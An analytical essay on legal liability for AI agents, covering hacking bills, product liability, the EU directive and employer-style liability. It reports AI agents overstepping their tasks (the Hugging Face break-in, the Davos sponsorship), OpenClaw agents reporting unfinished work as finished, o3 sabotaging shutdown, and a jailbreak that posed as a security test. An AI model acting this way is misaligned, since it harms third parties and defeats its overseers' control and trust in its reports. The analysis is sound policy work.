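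- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences.

The developer's duty covers many of the cases where no person chose the harm, because a victim wouldn't need to show that anyone wanted the break-in. After the 2026 incidents, the makers of the strongest models could hardly claim they had no reason to know of the risk. Most disputes would be about which safeguards were reasonable, and a company that omitted monitoring it already used elsewhere, as OpenAI did in July, would struggle to defend that choice.

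The operator's duty is less clear. MeriTalk's wording applies the recklessness requirement to the agent. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a court would have to decide whether software can do that or use an objective test like Ayres and Balkin's. Hawley's op-ed, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, instead said that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". Under that version, a court would judge only a person's state of mind, which courts know how to do. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that tricks a pensioner into sending money.

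On the day of the announcement, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill. It had not become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described what would happen if it passed. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors must start again. President Trump has repeatedly opposed new AI regulation.

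Conservative critics also object to the bill in principle. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares it to making carmakers pay when robbers use their product as a getaway car, and argues that the people who commit an act should answer for it. This is a good argument when a user orders a theft. But when an agent breaks in on nobody's orders, there is no such person to blame, and the company that made the agent is the only party left who could have prevented the break-in. RedState's other worry, that heavy liability would slow American companies in their competition with China, applies whether or not somebody directed the agent.

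There is a stronger objection to the criminal penalties. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports that participants at a congressional panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. Murphy has said that heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly or face prison. A "reason to know" standard is lower than the intent that hacking law usually requires, and it would be easier to defend if the bill used it only for fines and compensation.

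Other bills would make it easier to find whoever is responsible. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that would have NIST write standards to help companies identify the AI agents on their networks and the people behind them. The standards would help even when nobody directed an agent, because it could still be traced to a firm able to switch it off.

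### Is misuse still the larger danger?

Defenders of misuse rules can reply that people remain the greater threat because some want to cause as much harm as possible. A terrorist who wants a plague will look for the most lethal germ, whereas the agents of 2026 did damage while carrying out tasks. There is also strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. They got the model to help by claiming to be running a legitimate security test.

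This reply is convincing for weapons that could kill large numbers of people. No investigator has reported an AI agent that set out to hurt anyone, so checks on buyers of dangerous biological materials should keep their priority. The reply is weaker for computer break-ins, where harm that nobody ordered has already happened. OpenAI has confirmed some cases, and Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers have also tied OpenAI's agents to a May 2026 attack on the software registry RubyGems that involved hundreds of packages. OpenAI says it is investigating.

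Many controls work no matter who or what is acting. A locked freezer keeps a germ from both a thief and a laboratory robot, and changing a password makes the old one useless to any intruder who copied it. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer is a real laboratory with a good reason for the purchase. An AI agent that ordered through a respectable laboratory's account would probably pass the customer check, but the sequence check would work as it does for a human buyer. Companies that skipped the sequence check for trusted customers would lose the one check that still applies when the customer did not choose the order.

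## Can an AI that chooses actions after sale be judged as a defective product?

Hacking laws and export controls depend on finding someone with a harmful purpose, but product liability does not. If a defect in a product caused an injury, the maker pays even if nobody at the company was careless. This makes product liability an obvious place to look when an AI agent does harm that nobody ordered.

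US courts began to adopt this rule in the 1960s. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a man was using a home power tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit his forehead. The California Supreme Court held that he did not have to prove that the maker had been careless. It reasoned that makers should bear the cost of injuries from defective products, because the people who get hurt cannot protect themselves. European countries adopted a similar rule under a 1985 directive, a type of EU law that each member state must write into its own laws.

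### What counts as a defect?

US courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, such as a hairline crack in a bottle. A court can compare the cracked bottle with intact ones, so it does not have to judge the design.

A design defect affects every unit of a product. In most states the claimant has to describe a reasonable alternative design, such as a saw with a blade guard, that would have reduced a foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. A kitchen knife is not defective for being sharp, because nobody can make a knife that cuts only food. Some states, including California, also let a jury ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

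A warning defect is a missing instruction or caution, such as a medicine leaflet that omits a dangerous interaction with another drug.

Courts judge all three as of the moment the product left the maker's hands, so a carmaker is not liable for brakes that a garage later ruined. The rule relies on the premise that a product's behaviour is settled at manufacture, and AI agents put that premise in doubt.

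### The agent that bought a sponsorship

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case that the *New York Times* reported in March. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent worked overnight, contacting people involved in the forum and negotiating with a Swiss businessman. By the next day it had promised 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

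If Heyneman sued the agent's developer, he would struggle to show a manufacturing defect, because his copy of the software was probably the same as everyone else's. Software copies can be faulty, as on the one server that Knight Capital's technician missed, but an agent can make a bad choice even when its copy is perfect. His lawyer could cite the rules that some developers publish for their models' conduct to argue that the agent departed from its intended design. But every copy would have the same tendency to depart from those rules, so the court would have no sound copy to compare with his.

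A design claim looks much stronger, because the agent could have asked Heyneman before committing his money. Yao notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can ask for approval before they run certain commands, so this alternative design already exists. Yao would require confirmation before any act that is irreversible, affects a third party, has legal consequences or involves a significant sum.

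The rule about timing causes more trouble. A developer runs its online agent on computers that the developer owns or rents, and may change the model overnight. If the developer changed the model a week before the Davos negotiation, a court that looked only at the day Heyneman signed up would be judging a version no longer in use.

Causation is also harder to trace than with a lathe. The agent wrote the messages, the businessman negotiated terms, the organisers made their threat, and Heyneman decided to pay. US courts usually limit liability to foreseeable consequences, and neither the developer nor the user could have predicted that exact sequence. Yao reports that some scholars think it is enough for failures of this general kind to be foreseeable. Yao accepts that as a reason to impose a duty of care, but objects that it does not help a court divide blame between a developer and a user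 who may have given the agent broad powers.

Heyneman's claim would probably fail anyway, for a reason that has little to do with agency. He lost money, and US product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses. Courts leave such losses to contract law, and companies write the contracts. From January 2027, for example, JPMorgan Chase's terms will treat anything a customer's AI agent does in an account as authorised, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

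### Who made the thing that acted?

The Davos agent had an identifiable supplier, but in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that people assemble themselves. The team connected language models to OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a model memory, messaging accounts and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

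Each agent's operating instructions were in text files that both the agent and its owner could edit. The model's provider had shaped each agent's behaviour through training, and the owner had shaped it through instructions and permissions. The researchers saw agents obey strangers, disclose sensitive information and report unfinished work as finished. One agent tried to keep a secret by disabling its own email client, because it had no tool for deleting an email.

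If such an agent destroys its owner's files, the cause may be the model, the program, the owner's instructions or an edit the agent made itself. No maker supplied that exact combination. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unusually wide access and set out to break them, so the study is evidence of what can go wrong, not how often. Companies that sell finished agents also control more of these parts.

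### How has Europe changed the test?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaced the 1985 product liability rules, counts software as a product and covers products marketed from 9 December 2026. The original wording left out products first sold on that day, and a correction in May 2026 added them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand counts as its manufacturer, even if another firm built the model.

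Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect, so a claimant need not describe a better design. Courts must also consider any ability to keep learning after sale. The recitals, explanatory passages at the front of the law, address agents more directly. According to them, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm that the behaviour causes (Council of the European Union, 2024). Recitals guide judges but do not create duties by themselves.

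Under the directive, makers can usually escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose that defence if the defect came from software under their control, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A product counts as under their control while they can still update it. If continuous learning changes an AI system substantially, then under the recitals the result counts as newly marketed on the day of the change.

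Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Under the recitals, people suing over an AI system need not explain how it works to show that proof is too difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

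An outsider's part in the harm does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. If a stranger's email tricks a defective agent into deleting its owner's holiday photographs, the maker still owes the owner full compensation.

The directive compensates people, but not companies, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. Many of the harms agents have caused so far fall outside these limits.

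| Harm | Could the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent signs its user up for an expensive sponsorship | No | The loss is purely financial |
| An agent permanently deletes its owner's family photographs | Yes, if the agent is defective | Loss of private data counts |
| A chatbot contributes to a user's death | Yes, if the chatbot is defective | Death counts |
| Agents break into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests | No | The victim is a company |

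Harm during testing is also hard to cover, because a maker escapes liability if it proves that it had neither marketed the product nor put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects the recent incidents to a new debate about who should answer for such harm. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people and companies to sue over harm caused by someone's fault, including financial loss where national law allows such claims. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). In October 2026 the European Parliament's centrist parties were split over reviving AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

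Many countries are likely to miss the deadline for the product directive. About two months before it, only Hungary and Croatia had fully written the directive into national law, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Another 12 states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. An injured person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until the country has adopted it, although national judges must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

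The directive bars member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, except where it gives them a choice, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* finds notable differences among the national versions. Finland and Sweden, for example, require only that proof be difficult, not "excessively" difficult, which would help people suing over AI.

### What have US courts and lawmakers decided?

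The main US ruling on whether an AI system is a product came from a lawsuit over a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide after long conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google in October 2024. She argued that they were strictly liable for harm to minors from foreseeable use of their products.

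Makers of online services often argue that product liability does not apply to them because they provide a service. Families suing social media companies had already got around this argument by challenging features such as endless feeds and missing parental controls, rather than what other users posted. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as applying the same reasoning to a chatbot.

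In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. She held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages. She also declined to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

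In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the companies agreed in principle to settle it and several others without disclosing terms or admitting liability (Fortune, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, still expected years of litigation. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but a trial court's ruling does not bind them.

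The line Conway drew may suit agents better than chatbots. A chatbot's harm usually comes through its words, so its maker can say that the complaint is about expression. That argument is much harder to make if an agent deletes files or makes a payment. But the defects in *Garcia* concerned the app around the model, and Conway did not have to decide whether a model's choice could itself be a defect.

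California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted by Mondaq. But a claimant still has to prove a defect or carelessness, and a developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the user was at fault.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Victims could sue developers in federal court over unsafe design or missing warnings. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue too. Businesses that substantially modified or deliberately misused a system could also be liable, and developers could not use contract terms to escape liability. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

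### Is a bad choice a defect?

Some lawyers think the product approach can still work for AI agents because a court can treat the tendency to make such choices as the defect, without judging the choice itself. An airbag design that inflates without a crash once in 50,000 trips is defective, although it works properly on all the others. Yao applies this reasoning to agents that drift away from anything their users asked for, arguing that a developer has sold a defective design if its system can drift this way and isn't made to check back with the user. The *Benavides* jury similarly found Tesla partly responsible after hearing that the company had let Autopilot run on unsuitable roads.

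Developers can measure such tendencies by running the same task many times with and without a safeguard. OpenAI made this kind of comparison after the Hugging Face attack and found a hundredfold difference, which would give a claimant's lawyer very strong evidence of a safer alternative design.

Suppose a household agent tidies people's files a million times a year, and one time in 10,000 it permanently deletes something that costs the owner $2,000 to restore. That is 100 accidents and $200,000 in losses a year. The developer could make the agent ask before any permanent deletion, which would mean 50,000 questions a year. At ten seconds each, that would take about 139 hours of users' time, worth about $4,200 at $30 an hour. If asking prevented 90 of the 100 accidents, it would save $180,000. An agent that didn't ask would be defective under almost any version of the design test.

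The remaining ten accidents are harder. Assume that the developer has added the question, these ten owners clicked "yes" because the agent had described the files wrongly, and nobody knows a better design. One agent mistook a folder called "old junk" for rubbish and deleted it. Another deleted a folder called "wedding, keep". A human assistant who did the same would probably be blamed only for the second mistake, because courts ask what a careful person would have done with the same information. Under the design test, neither owner would win, because both agents had the same reasonable design.

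The main reason to doubt that product law is enough is that the design test judges an agent's overall policy, while its victim often complains about one decision. If courts treated every harmful decision as a defect, they would be making the developer insure its customers instead of looking for defects. Every capable agent will sometimes choose badly, just as every effective drug has side effects, so a tendency to choose badly can be a defect only above some acceptable rate. No court or regulator has yet set such a rate for AI agents in general.

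The European test works better, because the owner of the wedding photographs could argue that the public has a right to expect an agent to read a folder's name. But judges would still need some idea of what a competent agent does. The directive lets them presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction", and the recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Stanciuc reports that a Green member of the European Parliament made a similar comparison, saying that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. An exploding charger has obviously gone wrong, but the Davos agent got its user into the event, so a court could call its deal a malfunction only after deciding that a sensible agent would have asked first.

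The directive also excuses a maker if the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. No developer can use this defence after 2026 if the defect is the general tendency of agents to exceed their instructions, but a developer might succeed if it is the tendency to misread one kind of folder name. Eversheds Sutherland reads the defence as concerning the particular defect in question, which leaves room for the narrower argument.

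Courts could judge an AI's individual choices by the standard they apply to people. The law professor Ryan Abbott argued in 2018 that once a computer is safer than a reasonable person, courts should ask whether its act was negligent rather than whether its design was defective. The supplier would be liable if a reasonable person would have acted better. Because machines make strange mistakes that no person would make, a supplier could be liable even if its system had a far better record than any human assistant. Critics can object to this, but a driver with a perfect record is also liable for a single careless act.

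Yao wants courts to look for specific features in an AI agent instead of judging its conduct, since few judges or jurors have the expertise to decide whether an AI's output was reasonable. Courts can check whether the agent asked for confirmation, disclosed its uncertainty, checked its course against the user's goals and kept tamper-proof records. Missing records would count against the company that controlled them. This approach is practical, and it would have helped Heyneman prove a defect. But a checklist covers only the dangers someone anticipated, and people who answer many confirmation questions soon stop reading them, as Bainbridge's work on monitoring would suggest.

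Design claims are therefore a good way to make developers add safeguards they already know how to build, and much of the harm from agents in 2026 happened where such safeguards were missing. When an accident happens even though the developer did everything reasonable, product law either leaves the loss with the victim or has to use a standard of conduct from the law on people.

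## Can AI be governed like an employee?

Employers have always relied on clerks, drivers and managers who make their own decisions. Economists have studied how an employer can get such workers to do what it wants when it cannot watch them, and courts have worked out who pays when they injure somebody. Neither the economics nor the law requires the employer to have chosen each act in advance, so both might still apply to AI agents that pick their own steps, although both assume that the worker is a person with something to lose.

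### Paying for work nobody can see

Economists call the employer's difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal gives work to an agent whose interests differ from its own and who knows more about the job. The agent may know something the principal does not (hidden information), as when a builder knows whether a wall needs replacing and the householder does not. Or the agent may do something the principal cannot see (hidden action), as when the builder plasters over careless work.

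Suppose a salesperson can work hard on a contract or coast. Hard work raises the chance of winning the contract from 0.6 to 0.9, but the salesperson would need 30 in extra pay to make up for the time and strain. The employer sees only the result and can't reliably tell from it whether the salesperson worked hard, because one who coasts still wins six times in ten. On a fixed salary, the salesperson is better off coasting. With a bonus of *b* for winning, hard work raises expected pay by 0.3*b*, which makes up for the effort only if the bonus is at least 100.

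With a bonus of 100, the salesperson expects to collect 90 for effort that cost 30. An employer who could see the effort would pay 30 for it. Unless the employer can cut the salary to make up the difference, hidden action triples what the employer pays for hard work. The employer should then offer the bonus only if the contract is worth more than 300. If the effort were visible, paying for it would be worthwhile for any contract worth more than 100.

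In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, considers how such remedies apply to AI agents. He quotes the law scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money". The bonus in the example works because it outweighs the strain of hard work, but an AI agent feels no strain and has no use for a bonus. Kolt adds that many of an agent's failures come from lack of competence. If a customer-service agent gives a wrong answer because it has never encountered the question before, offering it a reward at that moment won't improve the answer.

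A developer could train an agent to value money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's argument that this would create the conflict of interest that employers and courts have spent centuries trying to control. The threat of confinement could deter an agent that valued its freedom, but the agent would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

| Lever | Effect on an employee | Effect on an AI agent |
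|---|---|---|
| Pay and fines | Make good work worth the effort | Little, unless its developer trains it to value money |
| Reputation | A bad reference costs future jobs | Little on the agent, though its maker may care |
| Dismissal | The threat deters, and removal ends the harm | Removal works if the agent cannot block it, but the threat may not deter |
| Permissions | Limit what a worker can sign or open | Work in much the same way, unless the agent gets round them |
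| Monitoring | Costly and incomplete | Full records are possible, but people cannot read them all |
| Training | Teaches skills and some habits | Shapes skills and aims together, with side effects |

Dismissing an AI agent by shutting it down is less certain to work than it looks. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the researchers changed the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down". Because the result is so sensitive to wording, it is weak evidence about how agents behave at work, but it is a good reason to keep the shutdown mechanism out of the agent's control.

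Like Bainbridge, Kolt doubts that people can monitor a machine that outperforms them, and a second AI system monitoring the first may share its faults. But he notes that software, unlike human workers, can keep a detailed record of everything it does, including its intermediate reasoning. He therefore makes "visibility" one of his three principles for governing agents, along with liability and "inclusivity", meaning that an agent should take account of people other than its user. The records are most useful if a person or system reads them in time, which did not happen before the Hugging Face breach.

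Training is the closest equivalent to a bonus. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, and the rewards change the model before it starts work. Like any payment by results, this can reward cheating. Suppose the salesperson could steal a rival's confidential bid, which takes no effort and wins 95% of the time. With the bonus of 100, theft is worth 95 on average, while honest hard work is worth 60 after subtracting the cost of effort. Conscience and fear of prison stop most salespeople from stealing, but a model that has learned only from results may have no equivalent restraint.

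Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, think incentives can still work on AI agents. In their view, any system that pursues a goal will avoid whatever makes the goal harder to reach. A fine that empties the account an agent uses to buy computing time would therefore deter the agent even if making money was not one of its goals.

The Hugging Face attack partly supports this, because the prospect of a strict scorer changed the agents' conduct, though for the worse. Employees look for loopholes too, so the attack does not prove that incentives are useless for AI agents, but it is a reason to keep permissions and monitoring instead of relying on a penalty.

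### Why do employers pay for their workers' wrongs?

Vicarious liability requires an employer to compensate the victim of a worker's wrong even if the employer was not careless. American lawyers often call this *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The worker is also liable, but few workers could pay for major damage, such as a warehouse burning down.

The rule also leads to better precautions, as the legal scholar Alan Sykes argued in 1984. Suppose a precaution costs 5,000 and cuts the chance of a loss of 1,000,000 from 2% to 1%. It reduces the expected loss by 10,000, so it is worth taking. A worker who has only 10,000 to lose won't take it, because spending 5,000 would reduce their own expected liability by only 100, from 200 to 100. An employer who must pay for the full loss will take it, because it reduces their expected liability by 10,000.

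An AI agent with no money saves nothing by taking the precaution, so the argument for making someone else pay is even stronger than it is for a human worker. But the employer has to be able to pay. A start-up with 300,000 in assets would save only 3,000 by taking the precaution, and would skip it as the worker did. Such a rule for AI agents would have to require small companies that run risky systems to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of funds.

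Employers are not liable for everything their workers do, a limit lawyers call the scope of employment. A firm is usually liable if its van driver hits a cyclist on a delivery round, but not if the crash happens when the driver has taken the van at the weekend to move a friend's furniture. The Restatements of Agency, which summarise US case law, exclude an independent course of conduct that the worker does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. In 1995 the California Supreme Court applied this limit when it held that a hospital was not vicariously liable for an employee who sexually assaulted a patient.

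The model that entered the Australian Medicare portal was looking for figures OpenAI had asked for. A human researcher who did that would probably have been acting within the scope of the job, because employers are generally liable for workers who break rules to finish an assigned task. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. OpenAI could say it assigned the agents a set of programs to exploit, and breaking into another company was a different kind of act. Hugging Face could reply that the agents broke in to pass OpenAI's test.

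The Restatement may make this argument unnecessary. Dickinson Wright points out that it treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent (a person or firm that acts on another's behalf). A company therefore cannot argue that its software was acting for its own purposes. For unauthorised acts, this is worse for companies than the rule for employees, but for ordinary accidents it may be better. A person who uses a tool with reasonable care usually does not have to pay when it hurts someone, whereas a careful employer still has to pay for harm caused by a careless worker.

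Some scholars would therefore extend the employer's rule, *respondeat superior*, to AI. Anat Lior would rather compare AI to employees than to products or animals, and would hold the people who use AI systems strictly liable (Lior 2020, reviewed in Raji and Bashir 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). Victims would not have to prove that there was a defect or that a manager was careless. However, it is hard to decide who counts as the user when several companies are involved in the system.

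An employer can also be at fault itself, by hiring a dangerous worker or failing to supervise one. Applying this rule to AI doesn't require a theory of what an AI agent is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and that published incidents have made it foreseeable to anyone who deploys an agent. It reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It describes strict liability for companies that deploy agents as an open question, and warns that companies may avoid agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk.

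### Who is bound when an AI agent speaks or signs?

Courts have found it easier to assign responsibility for what AI systems say than for accidents they cause. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

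According to Mondaq, the tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for what its website tells customers, whether on a fixed page or through a chatbot. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but in November 2026 Dickinson Wright still expected US courts to reach the same result. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, and it gave a bad answer, so the case did not test the harder question of an agent that acts outside its instructions.

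Deals depend on authority. Mondaq sets out how the existing categories might apply to AI agents:

- A user gives *actual authority* through instructions and settings, or by repeatedly letting the agent do a certain kind of task.
- A company creates *apparent authority* if its conduct leads an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent may act for it.
- A principal can *ratify* an unauthorised deal by knowingly accepting its benefits.

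The third category could have applied to Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent promised a sponsorship fee he had not approved. If he had accepted the sponsor's privileges, the organisers could have argued that he had accepted the fee. Nearly every US state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviews the contract.

Kolt shows how much a short instruction can leave open. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which sites the agent may use, whether it may hire help or when it should ask permission. A human manager given the same instruction would fill in the gaps from experience and from knowing what gets people sued or fired.

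### Which company is the employer?

An employee normally has one employer, but an AI agent may involve a developer that trained the model, a vendor that turned it into a product, a business that gave it passwords, and a member of staff who set it to work, sometimes without telling anyone. The law professor Eliza Mik, reviewing Kolt's article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, calls this the old problem of "many hands". She sees AI agents as unreliable software, and doubts that words such as "loyalty" explain more about them than bad programming and unclear instructions do.

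But conflicts of interest can arise without any feeling of disloyalty. Kolt describes an agent that haggles over a price for a buyer while another agent from the same company haggles for the seller. The company could favour one customer over the other by changing how its agents negotiate. AI agents can also create further agents. Convenience alone would not justify this under the ordinary law of agency, which allows a person acting for another to pass on the work only if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the two cannot communicate.

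One US lawsuit tests whether the supplier can count as the employer's legal agent. Derek Mobley, who says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday, a company whose software screens applicants for employers. In July 2024 the federal court in Northern California ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that his discrimination claims could proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of those employers. In May 2025 the judge let him seek to represent other applicants aged 40 or over in his age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling establishes that Workday discriminated. In November 2026 the law firm Dickinson Wright still described the case as one the court had allowed to proceed.

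The legal agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company with its own assets and duties, so the court did not have to decide whether software can be an agent. The case is therefore useful for finding a second defendant when an employer delegates a decision to a vendor's system, but less useful when an AI agent does something neither company asked for.

Companies try to settle liability by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Mondaq expects suppliers to limit the damages they might owe and to require customers to keep a person supervising the agent. Large customers may be able to demand that the supplier promise to cover their losses instead. These terms don't bind injured third parties or regulators, and courts may look closely at a disclaimer from a company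 that in practice designed or controlled the agent.

Such terms can also leave nobody with a reason to prevent the harm. Suppose the precaution that costs 5,000 is a change in how the developer trains its model, and the contract makes the customer bear any loss. The developer then saves nothing by making the change. The customer would save 10,000 and could offer to pay for the change, but has no way to check whether the developer has done the work or whether the work was effective. The customer then has a principal-agent problem with the developer rather than with the AI agent.

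Courts could make each company answer for the precautions it controls, rather than choose a single employer. The developer would pay for dangerous training, the business using the AI for excessive permissions, and both for a loss that either could have prevented. A victim should be able to recover in full from any responsible company, which could then claim a share from the others. This would lead to more lawsuits between companies, but they are better placed than the victim to find out what went wrong.

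### Can an AI agent have duties?

A stricter objection is that vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a worker's wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit a wrong because it owes nobody a duty. If a lorry driver was careful and hit a cyclist anyway, the employer is not vicariously liable. One reply is that courts can judge the agent's act as if a person had done it. That is enough for compensation in most cases, since a court can judge a break-in or a deleted archive without deciding what duty the agent owed.

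Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues go further in a 2025 article on "law-following AI", summarised in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). They want developers to design advanced agents that refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit the people the agents work for. They point out that the law of agency has always assumed that human agents "maintain an independent obligation to follow the law". An accountant who forges a signature on the boss's orders knows that this can lead to prison. A dishonest boss could delegate crimes to an AI agent that had no such obligation and never hesitated.

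The proposal would give the model in the salesperson example a reason to reject theft, which training only on results does not. It would also apply when no user is involved, as in a developer's own tests. But it depends on developers training the behaviour reliably, which they have not yet managed for simpler instructions.

Even an agent that obeyed every law could do damage. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that existing laws were written for people, and that some acts that are harmless at human speed become harmful when AI systems do them at superhuman scale. A person who tries a few addresses on a website does no harm, but Dickinson Wright cites reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. *Legal Alignment* suggests that agents may also need to reason about a law's purpose, as lawyers do, and that legislators may need to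 change some laws.

A duty to obey the law also does not protect people from an agent that misunderstands its situation. Better values would not have corrected Mythos 5's mistaken belief that the internet it was using was fake, but an instruction to stop and ask a person when in doubt might have.

### Which copy did it?

A company can identify which employee was driving its van, but it may be harder to trace an action to a particular AI agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that asks an AI agent to improve its internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults other companies' models and passes work to small open-source models. Three months later the FBI calls because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's access points. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody will admit to owning the program that approved the route.

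The problem of identity has two parts. "Thin" identity means connecting each act to a responsible person or company, and "thick" identity means telling AI agents apart by their goals, so that a penalty reaches the one that did wrong. Penalising the wrong copy of an AI would be like punishing Anna for what her twin sister Betty does, which gives Betty no reason to stop if she does not care about Anna.

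To compensate a victim, courts usually need to know only which company is responsible for an AI agent, not which copy caused the harm. Courts can already hold a corporation responsible when nobody knows which employee was to blame, so Hugging Face does not need to know which of OpenAI's 700 agents broke in first. Compensation is harder when the copies might belong to different companies. Researchers connected the RubyGems attack to OpenAI partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names, and victims should not have to depend on clues like that.

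Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its acts would carry a digital certificate traceable to its publicly registered owners. The agent with the master key could give other agents limited permissions, such as letting one copy inspect a network without changing it and another spend up to $100. Anything done under the certificate would count as the A-corp's act, which would end arguments about whether an agent had acted within the scope of its employment.

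The proposal also gives AI agents something to lose. An agent needs money and computing power for nearly any goal, so if the A-corp holds both, a damages award becomes a penalty that the agents in charge will try to avoid. They would have reason to share control only with agents whose goals match their own. A-corps that chose the wrong agents would run out of funds and disappear, and those that remained would act more or less as single, identifiable agents. The proposal doesn't require AI agents to be conscious or have moral rights.

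There is good reason to doubt the second half of this plan, because Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they invested. If an owner puts 200,000 into an A-corp, the precaution that costs 5,000 would reduce the owner's expected loss by only 2,000. The owner would then have too little financial reason to take it, which is the problem that vicarious liability was meant to solve. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already hold owners liable beyond their investment if they have underfunded the company or used it to hide fraud, and can hold them liable for their own negligence. They would accept wider liability if experience showed it was necessary.

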